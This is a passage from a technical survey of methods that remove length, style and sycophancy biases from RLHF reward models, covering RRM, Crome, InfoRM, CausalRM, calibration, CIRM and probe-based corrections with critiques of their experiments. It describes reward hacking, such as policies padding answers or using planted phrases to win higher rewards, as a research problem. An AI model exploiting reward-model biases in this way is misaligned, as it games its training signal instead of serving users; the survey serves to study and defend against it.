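ODIN and DIR weaken a statistical link between the reward and a bias feature. Causal methods have a stricter goal: if only an irrelevant feature of an answer changes, its reward should stay the same. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call this counterfactual invariance, a term from earlier work on text classification. Let $T$ be a prompt with its answer, $Z$ the bias feature, and $T(z)$ the prompt and answer as they would have been if the feature had the value $z$. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

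$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

A reward model whose scores have zero correlation with length may still reward padding, and a model that is invariant to length may still have scores that correlate with it. Suppose half the answers in a dataset have 100 tokens and deserve 2 points, while the other half have 300 tokens and deserve 1. A reward model that adds 1 point for the extra length gives every answer 2 points, so reward and length have zero correlation. But if a policy pads a good short answer to 300 tokens, that answer's score rises from 2 to 3. An invariant reward model would still give it 2, but that model's scores on the original dataset would correlate negatively with length because the long answers there are worse.

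Ideally, developers would train on pairs of answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, but such pairs are hard to make. Wang and Zhao's group give the example of turning a 100-token answer into a 50-token answer that is otherwise the same. Some causal methods avoid the problem by intervening in an already trained reward model as it scores answers, but most change how the model is trained.

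### Matching scores across length groups

Wang and Zhao's group sort answers into 10 to 30 bins by length and penalise differences between the bins' reward distributions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(p_m(r),\, p_{m'}(r)\big)$$

Here $p_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) finds the function in a flexible family whose average differs most between two groups, then squares that difference. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It would therefore detect a curved bias in which only medium-length answers get a bonus, which both a linear correlation and DIR's yes/no label can miss.

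But matching distributions can erase real differences in quality. In the example above, the biased reward model gives both length groups the same scores and isn't penalized, while the invariant one is. Wang and colleagues describe matching as only a necessary condition for invariance. Even that depends on their causal diagram's assumption that the aspects of an answer unaffected by length are also statistically independent of it. The assumption fails if better writers write longer answers.

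A second, conditional version matches the bins separately within the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose annotators chose 60% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones, and were right each time. A perfect reward model would give long answers higher scores on average. The unconditional penalty would discourage this, while the conditional one would allow it. The conditional penalty could still erase a difference within the chosen group.

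One of the group's side experiments shows that matching can reduce accuracy. They trained policies with PPO to label reviews as positive or negative, after filtering the data so that positive reviews were tied to one topic, such as food. On Yelp reviews, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from 59–79% to at least 97%. On film reviews, it reduced the bias but lowered average accuracy from 74% to 59%, whereas the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%. The film-review result is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for the conditional penalty, and the group leave the trade-off to future work.

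For length, they trained reward models and policies from Llama-3-8B on AlpacaFarm data. They ran PPO with 60 combinations of settings for the new method and 56 for an ordinary reward model, most of them with a length penalty. Both versions of the method had higher win scores against the starting model than the baseline did, but the paper shows this only in plots. Larger values of $\lambda$ made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. All the data came from the same source, so the experiment tests generalisation only to new prompts of the same kind.

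The sycophancy experiment also used PPO, unlike the sycophancy corrections described earlier. The training data contained questions followed by "I think the answer is [the correct answer] but I'm really not sure". The group added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer 80% of the time and to the rejected one 20%. They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. Averaged over three PPO runs, this share was 92.7% with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

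This measure exaggerates the change. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, 92.7% would correspond to a 99.8% chance per answer, and 19.8% to a 96.8% chance. The policy could still be using the phrase almost all the time. The user's suggestion was correct, which made the phrase true, so the experiment measures the removal of a verbal habit rather than of sycophancy. The test prompts had the same form as the training prompts, and the phrase was identical.

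### RRM: answers borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two causes of a preference: how well an answer serves its prompt, and "artifacts", such as length or bold type, that would look the same under any prompt. To separate them, it adds training pairs that use answers to other prompts.

For each prompt, the method picks two other examples from the dataset at random. This gives six answers, two written for the prompt and four written for other prompts. The method labels both of the prompt's own answers, including the rejected one, as better than each of the other four, which adds eight pairs. It also pairs those four with one another and labels the resulting six pairs as ties.

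Suppose 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones contain bold type. In the eight added pairs that have a winner, half of the winners and half of the losers contain bold type, so it doesn't help predict the label in those pairs. Singhal's group had already tried using answers to other prompts as rejected answers, with mixed results for the policy. RRM also adds ties and pairs in which an originally rejected answer wins.

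Training on these pairs isn't guaranteed to remove the causal effect of artifacts on the preference, although Liu and Xiong's group claim to prove that it does. A reward model could give a large bonus to on-topic answers and a small extra bonus to on-topic answers with bold type. It would fit every added pair and still favour bold in the original pairs. The method also treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as irrelevant, although clear writing is better than garbled writing under any prompt. Mao and colleagues, at NeurIPS 2025, similarly split the reward itself into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. Here too, the part that doesn't depend on the prompt can reflect real quality.

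The experiments used 700,000 preference pairs from several public datasets and a judge built on Gemma-2-9B-it, an open Google model. The judge compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one. The group had 2.4 million examples after dropping the added pairs that an ordinary judge already handled well. On RewardBench, which tests the judge on preference data from another source, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose 14 points on hard chat and fell 4 points on reasoning.

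For the policy tests, the group used Gemma-2-9B-it for best-of-N and trained it with DPO on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 and average answer lengths in characters.

| Selection or training | Reward model | Length-controlled | Raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best-of-8 | RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
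| Best-of-64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best-of-64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

RRM's answers won more often than the ordinary reward model's even on the raw measure, while being 29 to 42% shorter, so a judge's preference for length can't explain the result. Much of the causal argument depends on the ties, but they made almost no difference. On MT-Bench, RRM raised the DPO policy's score from 7.27 to 8.31, slightly below the 8.39 for ODIN and 8.44 for RRM without ties.

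The table doesn't include Gemma-2-9B-it without selection or training, so part of the gain may come from avoiding damage from the ordinary reward model. The evaluation prompts were new, but they were everyday instructions like many in training, so the results are only weak evidence that the policy improves on other kinds of task.

To test RRM on a planted bias, researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. At test time, they added the same phrase to some of the best-of-N candidates. The ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than RRM did.

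### Crome: rewriting one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides causal methods into those that weaken the influence of irrelevant features, such as RRM, and those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones, such as Crome, though Crome does both. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), who introduced Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the chosen answer.

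A rewrite that improves clarity may also make the answer longer, so these pairs alone could teach a new length bias. Crome therefore places answer pairs, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For two tied answers whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2 points. (The paper's combined formula subtracts this term, which would push tied scores apart. It should add it.) Developers never have to name a bias feature, but they do have to trust the language model's idea of quality.

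Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the extra pairs. These are RewardBench accuracies, in percent, for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-it.

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

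Crome's lead over RRM comes mainly from safety, while RRM scores higher on hard chat, the section closest to the problem of polished but wrong answers. Some of the safety gain may come from information about harmful requests in the pairs Gemini writes for Crome, since RRM doesn't use another model. Crome also beat RRM when the smaller open model Gemma-3-27B-it wrote the pairs, by 85.2% to 82.5% with a judge that compares answers directly, so its lead doesn't depend on Gemini in particular.

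The group also tested Crome on reWordBench, which changes RewardBench's inputs in 23 ways that should leave the right choice unchanged, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. This comes closer to testing invariance than an ordinary benchmark does, and Crome's training did not include these changes. With the direct-comparison judge, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of the 23. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of its lead over RRM on the changed inputs therefore comes from higher accuracy on the original inputs, not from lower sensitivity to the changes.

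To test Crome at the policy level, Srivastava's group used best-of-N on RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. Gemma-2-9B-it wrote the answers and GPT-4 judged them. With 32 candidates, Crome's choice beat the ordinary reward model's in 44.8% of cases, lost in 21.9% and tied in the rest. The result against RRM was almost the same. The win rates were published without answer lengths, so part of the lead could reflect GPT-4's bias toward longer answers. Best-of-N also can't show what a policy would learn from training on Crome's rewards.

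### InfoRM: compressing everything

*InfoRM* (2024) applies the information bottleneck to the reward model's whole internal representation. An encoder turns each prompt and answer into a distribution over a compressed state $s$, and the reward head scores a random sample from it. As *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a follow-up, gives the objective, training minimises

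$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \gamma \sum_{y \in \{y^w,\, y^l\}} \mathrm{KL}\big[p(s \mid x,y)\,\|\,\psi(s)\big]$$

where $\psi$ is a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the answer and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the compression. An encoder that passed on nothing about the answer would make the second term zero. Every detail it does pass on raises that term, so training keeps a detail only if it helps enough in predicting preferences.

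This criterion can discard noise, but it can't distinguish a good reason for a preference from a bad one. In the earlier example, where annotators chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, the encoder would keep information about length if the penalty for keeping it were smaller than the 0.02 reduction in loss, whether or not length makes answers better.

### CausalRM: two parts, one of which sets the reward

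Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend InfoRM by giving the unwanted information somewhere else to go. Their method, CausalRM, takes the hidden state $h$ from the reward model's last layer and encodes it in two parts. The causal part $z^c$ has 128 dimensions and should contain whatever determines the reward. The non-causal part $z^n$ has 512 and should contain the rest, such as length or style. Three linear layers then use these parts:

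- The reward head reads only $z^c$ and produces the score.
- The reconstruction head reads both parts and tries to recover $h$, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away.
- The adversarial head reads only $z^n$ and learns to predict which answer annotators chose. During training, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the signal that this head sends back, so the encoder learns to make its predictions worse.

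The encoder and the first two heads minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}^{c} + \lambda_n\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}^{n} + \lambda_{\mathrm{rec}}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2 - \lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss on the reward head's scores. The two KL terms compress the two parts as in InfoRM. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the adversarial head's Bradley-Terry loss, which the encoder is trained to increase. After training, only the reward head is needed.

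CausalRM's adversarial head is trained to predict reward from $z^n$, the part of the representation that the reward ignores. Debiasing requires keeping bias out of $z^c$, the part that sets the reward, which is where DIR applies its bias classifier. Nothing in CausalRM's loss identifies length as irrelevant, so if length helps predict the labels, training favors moving it out of $z^n$, where the adversarial head could use it. The reconstruction term still requires length to be stored somewhere, and the only other place is $z^c$.

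Yang's group prove that the causal factors can be recovered if the data come from several environments in which the irrelevant features vary, and if the learned $z^c$ does not depend on the environment. But the loss doesn't use environment labels, so training doesn't enforce this independence. The case for CausalRM therefore depends on its experiments.

### How different the test data were

Yang and colleagues ran separate experiments on mathematics and dialogue, and tested each on data from the training source and from elsewhere.

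For mathematics, the training data were right and wrong solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH. The reward models were tested on held-back training data and on five new collections of problems, Algebra222, GSM-Hard, ASDiv, MAWPS and SVAMP. In the new collections, the subject is still mathematics and the better solution is still the correct one. They also seem to be easier, since an ordinary reward model scored 83.0% on them and 67.9% on the held-back data.

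The dialogue experiment changed the data more. Training used Anthropic's HH conversations. The other test sets were MT-Bench; PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety; SHP, which uses votes on Reddit; and TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with false ones. These sets differed from the training data in both the questions and the reasons for preferring an answer.

The table shows the reward models' accuracy on fixed pairs and the share of mathematics problems that policies solved after PPO. GoalRM is a competing method that adds a contrastive loss to help the reward model distinguish good answers from bad ones. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

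| Reward model | Maths pairs: same source | Other sources | Dialogue pairs: same source | Other sources | Problems solved: same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
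| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

CausalRM had the best average in every column, and its gains on fixed pairs were larger than the variation between runs. On dialogue from other sources, CausalRM beat the ordinary reward model by 7.7 points on TruthfulQA and 3.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the two were about equal on MT-Bench and SHP. All four reward models scored below 55% on SHP, little better than guessing, so none of them generalized to Reddit votes.

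### What PPO did with the rewards

The mathematics policies started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model already tuned for the subject. On problem sets absent from the RL prompts, the policy trained with CausalRM beat the one trained with an ordinary reward model by 6.5 points. Nearly two-thirds of that lead came from GSM-Hard, where CausalRM's policy scored 71.0% and the other scored 50.3%. The lead over GoalRM's policy was only 1.1 points. These results are evidence of improvement on new problem sets, but not on a different kind of task.

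InfoRM's collapse was partly due to formatting, because as PPO continued, its policy often left out the boxed final answer that the scoring program checks. Yang's group set InfoRM's compression weight to the recommended 0.1 and CausalRM's to 0.001. When they raised CausalRM's weight to 0.01, its accuracy fell. If the two weights are on the same scale, InfoRM may have been compressed far too heavily for this task.

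For dialogue, the group trained policies from a supervised fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and had Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model, compare them. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that CausalRM's policy won, tied and lost.

| Opponent's reward model | HH prompts | Prompts from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2 / 21.6 / 6.2 | 60.5 / 28.9 / 10.6 |
| Ordinary | 54.8 / 33.1 / 12.1 | 51.3 / 32.6 / 16.1 |
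| GoalRM | 42.3 / 41.6 / 16.1 | 31.6 / 50.6 / 17.8 |
| InfoRM | 45.5 / 37.6 / 16.9 | 38.7 / 41.8 / 19.5 |

CausalRM's policy won more often than it lost against every opponent, though there were many ties. Two other judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-k2.5, also favoured it on average against each opponent. Some prompts were quite different from HH conversations, so these results are better evidence of generalisation to new tasks than the mathematics results.

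The size of the advantage is less certain. The paper's separate bootstrap analysis puts the lead over the ordinary reward model, measured as wins minus losses, at 17 to 28 points, but the lead in the main results is larger than that on all six test sets. The paper also doesn't report answer lengths, and its judging prompt doesn't mention length, so a policy that had learned to write longer answers could have won some of these comparisons because of their length.

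None of these experiments tests whether the reward model also helps a policy that starts from a different base model. In every CausalRM experiment, the reward model and the policy came from the same base model, as they did when Wang and Zhao's group and Liu and Xiong's group trained policies.

### Length sensitivity

To measure sensitivity to length, Yang's group sorted the correct solutions in their GSM8K and MATH test data into groups by length and calculated the average reward in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the matching method of Wang and Zhao's group and 0.12 for ODIN, even though the last two target length directly.

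The baselines in this test mostly gave longer solutions lower rewards, so there was no bias towards length for CausalRM to remove. Longer solutions may also belong to harder problems, where a reward model has lower confidence that the answer is right. The test did not vary the length of individual solutions, so the flat curve shows that rewards were nearly unrelated to length in this dataset but does not establish counterfactual invariance. The solutions came from the same source as the training data, and none were generated by a trained policy.

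### The "sycophancy" test

Yang's group studied what they call sycophancy using the phrase from the RRM experiment, "Sure, here is the response:". They first fine-tuned the base model to use the phrase often, then added it to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the HH training data. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the chosen one about 16 times out of 17.

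In the test pairs, each answer had a 30% chance of getting the phrase, whether chosen or rejected. The table gives accuracy in percent and the difference from the accuracy of the same type of reward model trained and tested without the phrase.

| Reward model | HH pairs | Change | Other sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2 | −11.4 | 53.9 | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 62.2 | −8.9 | 56.9 | −3.8 |
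| InfoRM | 66.8 | −4.0 | 57.3 | −2.5 |
| ODIN | 66.7 | n/a | 57.5 | n/a |
| Score matching | 67.1 | n/a | 57.9 | n/a |
| CausalRM | 70.6 | −1.7 | 61.2 | −1.1 |

About 42% of test pairs should have the phrase in just one answer. A reward model that relied only on the phrase in those pairs, and judged the others as accurately as before, would lose about 9 points on HH. The ordinary model lost 11.4, so it had probably also learned less about content, because the phrase alone predicted so many training labels. CausalRM avoided most of this loss without the phrase being specified in advance.

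The planted opening phrase doesn't express agreement, so the experiment tests resistance to that phrase rather than to sycophancy. The HH result comes from new pairs of the same kind as those used in training. The other datasets had new questions and new reasons for preferring an answer but used the same phrase, so they don't show how CausalRM would handle a different one. Yang's group did not train a policy on these reward models.

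Removing parts of CausalRM suggests that its accuracy depends heavily on compression. Without the adversarial head, accuracy on the HH pairs fell by 3.3 points. Without either KL term, it fell by 24.6 points, to below chance. On mathematics, removing the adversarial head lowered scores by 3.1 points on problems from the training source and 4.1 on the others. The worry that the head would push bias features into $z^c$ therefore didn't come true here, though the reason isn't clear from these experiments.

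### Changing only the final answer

In the paper's most direct causal test, Yang's group changed only the boxed final answer in mathematical solutions, a change that should affect the reward. For each of seven datasets, they made 100 correct solutions wrong and 100 wrong solutions correct. CausalRM lowered the reward for 86.1% of the newly wrong solutions and raised it for 86.6% of the newly correct ones. The corresponding figures were 65.0% and 63.7% for the ordinary reward model, and 29.1% and 27.6% for InfoRM.

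Five of the seven datasets were absent from training, so the result covers both new and familiar problem collections. It shows that CausalRM is more sensitive to wrong answers, which would help explain its policy's better mathematics scores. The group did not run the corresponding test for length, in which padding a solution should not change its reward.

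## Correcting a reward model after training

ODIN, DIR and CausalRM all work during reward-model training, so they don't help developers who download a finished reward model and then find that it rewards length too much. Three other methods do not change the trained weights. One corrects the scores, another resets some of the neurons that produce them, and the third removes a direction from the last hidden state.

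### Subtracting a curve fitted to length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward as the sum of two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(c(y))$$

Here $r^*$ is the reward the answer deserves, $c(y)$ is a measurable feature such as length in characters, and $b$ is the undeserved bonus for that feature. Estimating the bonus requires only a batch of answers that the reward model has already scored, with no human labels.

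Calibration first fits a curve of reward against length with LOESS, a standard smoothing technique (the version used here is also known as LOWESS). To find the curve's height at 2,000 characters, for example, LOESS takes the scored answers closest to that length, fits a straight line to them with the closest weighted most, and reads off the line's value at 2,000. Further rounds of fitting give less weight to answers far from the curve, so that a few odd scores don't distort it. Calibration then subtracts the curve's height at each answer's length from that answer's score.

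Suppose three answers with 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 characters have scores of 1.2, 1.9 and 1.6, and the outer two get half the weight of the middle one. At 2,000 characters, the line passes through their weighted average:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1.2 + 1.9 + 0.5 \times 1.6}{2} = 1.65$$

The middle answer is therefore 0.25 above the curve. Suppose a 500-character answer to the same prompt scored 1.5, and the curve's height at 500 characters is 0.95. This answer is 0.55 above the curve. The middle answer scored 0.4 higher than the 500-character answer before calibration, but scores 0.3 lower afterwards.

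Zhao's bias fitting also uses a curve, but it keeps training the reward model against that curve. Calibration needs much less compute, taking 30 seconds on a single processor for 300,000 answers. However, Huang's group make the strong assumption that answers of any two lengths deserve the same reward on average, so calibration overcorrects where longer answers are somewhat better.

On RewardBench, calibration cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023 across 33 reward models. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character cut it only to 0.209, because the same penalty is too small for some reward models and too large for others. The paper's headline accuracy gain, an average of 3.11 points, comes from applying the fixed penalty before calibrating. In theory, the penalty should make no difference, because calibration subtracts a curve fitted with local straight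 lines, which cancels any linear penalty exactly. Any difference between calibrating with and without the penalty must therefore come from settings or code.

To test the effect on trained policies, Huang and colleagues used two reward models to rank five answers to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with DPO on the best and worst answers. Compared with the original rewards, calibrated rewards raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. The fixed penalty gave most of that benefit. In one Llama experiment, the win rate was 41.0% with the original reward, 48.4% with the penalty and 50.5% with calibration. DPO also lowered the policies' average score on eight ability benchmarks, in the worst case from 63.7 to 55.3, and both corrections reduced the drop.

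Calibration works for any feature a program can count. When Huang's group fitted the curve to the number of lists instead of length, RewardBench accuracy rose by 1.86 points on average.

### Resetting neurons that track a feature

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look for the source of the bias inside the reward model. Their method, CIRM, targets five features at once: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, and overlap, which is the share of the answer's tokens that also appear in the prompt. It has three steps:

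1. Run the reward model on 500 RewardBench examples and record how active each neuron is at the last token.
2. For each feature, pick the $k$ neurons whose activity has the most positive correlation with it and the $k$ with the most negative.
3. When scoring new answers, set each of these neurons to its median activity over the 500 examples.

For example, a neuron might have an activity of 0.2 on short answers and 1.4 on long ones, with a median of 0.7. CIRM sets it to 0.7 for both answers in a pair, so it can no longer contribute to the gap between them. If $m^*$ stands for all the medians, the corrected gap is

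$$r(x,y_1;\,m^*) - r(x,y_2;\,m^*)$$

In causal analysis, this is a controlled direct effect, the effect of changing the answer while the chosen neurons stay fixed. Fixing the neurons is a causal intervention, but CIRM selects them by correlation, so some may also carry useful information. Other neurons can carry the same information about length, in which case fixing the chosen ones will not remove the bias.

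Shinoda and colleagues tested CIRM on two small reward models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (described as 7 billion), and compared it with calibration and the fixed penalty. CIRM reset 1.7% of GRM's neurons and 0.085% of FsfairX's. Most neurons that tracked the five features were in the early layers. The table shows percent accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
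|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM | Fixed penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| GRM | Calibration | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

Calibration nearly closed the gap between easy and hard accuracy on GRM but lowered normal accuracy by 1.3 points. On FsfairX it overcorrected, and the reward model did 20 points better when the wrong answer had the richer style. CIRM narrowed the gap by only 2 points on GRM and slightly widened it on FsfairX. Shinoda's group sees an advantage in CIRM avoiding the trade-off between easy and hard pairs, but a method that leaves most of the bias in place will also avoid it.

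The group also repeated the DPO experiment with the same two starting policies. Each cell below gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, then the raw win rate, in percent.

| Starting policy and reward model | No correction | Fixed penalty | Calibration | CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | 37.5 / 47.5 | 44.5 / 40.2 | 39.8 / 47.6 | 41.9 / 50.1 |
| Llama, FsfairX | 37.8 / 49.7 | 44.0 / 46.9 | 43.1 / 47.1 | 39.5 / 51.2 |
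| Gemma, GRM | 58.8 / 57.2 | 61.5 / 50.0 | 59.9 / 55.6 | 59.2 / 56.6 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 55.3 / 58.6 | 61.0 / 54.6 | 60.6 / 51.3 | 57.8 / 60.5 |

The fixed penalty, the simplest correction, had the highest length-controlled win rate in all four rows. CIRM had the highest raw win rate in three of them, but raw win rates are biased towards long answers, and CIRM's answers were about as long as those of the uncorrected policies. Calibration helped in all four rows, though its gains of 1 to 5 points were smaller than Huang and colleagues reported.

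Debiasing probably did not cause CIRM's gains with FsfairX. The answer that FsfairX picked as best was the longer of the pair 63.2% of the time without correction and 63.4% of the time with CIRM. The preference for bold type also rose slightly. If the training data were no less biased, the improvement of about 2 points in the length-controlled win rate may be variation between runs. Leaving out each of the five features in turn gave the Llama policy win rates between 37.1% and 40.0%, a range that includes the uncorrected result.

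The evidence is better for GRM. Among the answers picked, CIRM lowered the share that were longer from 54.9% to 51.7% and the share with more exclamation marks from 67.6% to 61.9%. On Gemma with GRM, the fixed penalty had the side effect of raising the policy's average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66, and calibration raised it to 0.62. With CIRM, the average was 0.49.

### Removing a direction from the hidden state

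Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, make their correction just before the reward head. They collect hidden states for two sets of answers that differ in one feature, such as verbose and concise solutions to the same problems. Subtracting one average from the other and scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction $p$, called a linear probe. The correction removes the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along this direction:

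$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\|\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\|}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing along $p$ remains. If the reward head is linear with weights $w$, the corrected reward is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p)$$

This method subtracts a probe score from the reward, as Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy correction does, except that the reward head determines the score's weight. If the reward model gives no weight to verbosity, $w^{\top}p = 0$ and the correction does nothing. If it penalises verbosity, $w^{\top}p$ is negative, so the correction restores some of the reward that long answers lost.

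Fein's group applied this to five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the leader on RewardBench 2 at the time. The others are a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older DeBERTa-based model from 2023.

The test for length bias compared a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem with two correct ones. The wrong solution and the concise correct one were about equally long (184 and 171 words on average), while the verbose correct one averaged 477 words. The test for uncertainty added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of a correct answer and measured how much less often it beat a wrong answer. The table shows these results before and after correction, in percent or percentage points. The last column, for the uncorrected models only, shows how often each model preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user on questions it otherwise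 got right.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats wrong | Verbose correct beats wrong | Loss from hedging | Agrees with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 63.3 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 58.3 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 30.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 23.7 |
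| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 43.1 |

Only DeBERTa was biased towards long answers. It couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, so its score of 83.7% on verbose solutions came from length alone. The four newer models were biased against long answers and often preferred a wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers curated the training data to avoid rewarding verbosity, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this went too far. The newer models' lower scores on verbose solutions may be partly justified, because a language model wrote those solutions and could have added mistakes to the working. Removing the length direction closed most of the gap for three of the newer models. The improvement for Skywork's Llama model was not statistically significant.

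All five models penalised hedging, and the probe removed nearly all of the penalty. Ideally, a reward model would prefer a direct answer when the answer is right and a hedged one when it is wrong. The correction brought the models closer to this. On MMLU questions that Skywork's Llama model judged correctly, its preference for the direct version of the right answer fell from 99.7% to 65.4%. On questions it got wrong, the preference fell from 98.6% to 33.7%.

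Removing a direction can also discard useful information. In another test, Fein's group attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the label a reward model preferred correlated with the answer's correctness. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8B Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model. Half-strength correction left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

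Probes also partly corrected a third bias, position. When a prompt listed several options, accuracy depended on the position of the correct one. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models usually favoured the first. On multiple-choice mathematics, the correction cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but left that of Skywork's Llama model at about 7.7.

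These corrections had little effect on accuracy elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, the five models' average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length probe and did not change with the uncertainty probe.

### Why agreement is harder to remove

The same technique failed on sycophancy. Fein's group built a probe from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion and removed the direction it identified. On MMLU, this reduced the Allen AI model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also reduced acceptance of correct suggestions from 82.6% to 37.2%. On the mathematics questions, acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

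Part of the reason is that their probe captures agreement of any kind, so removing it removes agreement with true claims as well as false ones. A better probe would separate the two, and the group tested whether this was possible from the hidden states. They trained a linear classifier to tell two kinds of answer apart, removed the direction it used, and trained another. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Each cell gives the range over the five models.

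| Distinction | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose or concise | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged or direct | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position of the answer | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with a false or a true claim | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model-specific style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Removing a single direction works for length and uncertainty because that direction holds most of the information about them. For sycophancy, even the first classifier did little better than guessing on most of the models. If the last hidden state represents sycophantic and warranted agreement in the same way, a linear correction can't separate them.

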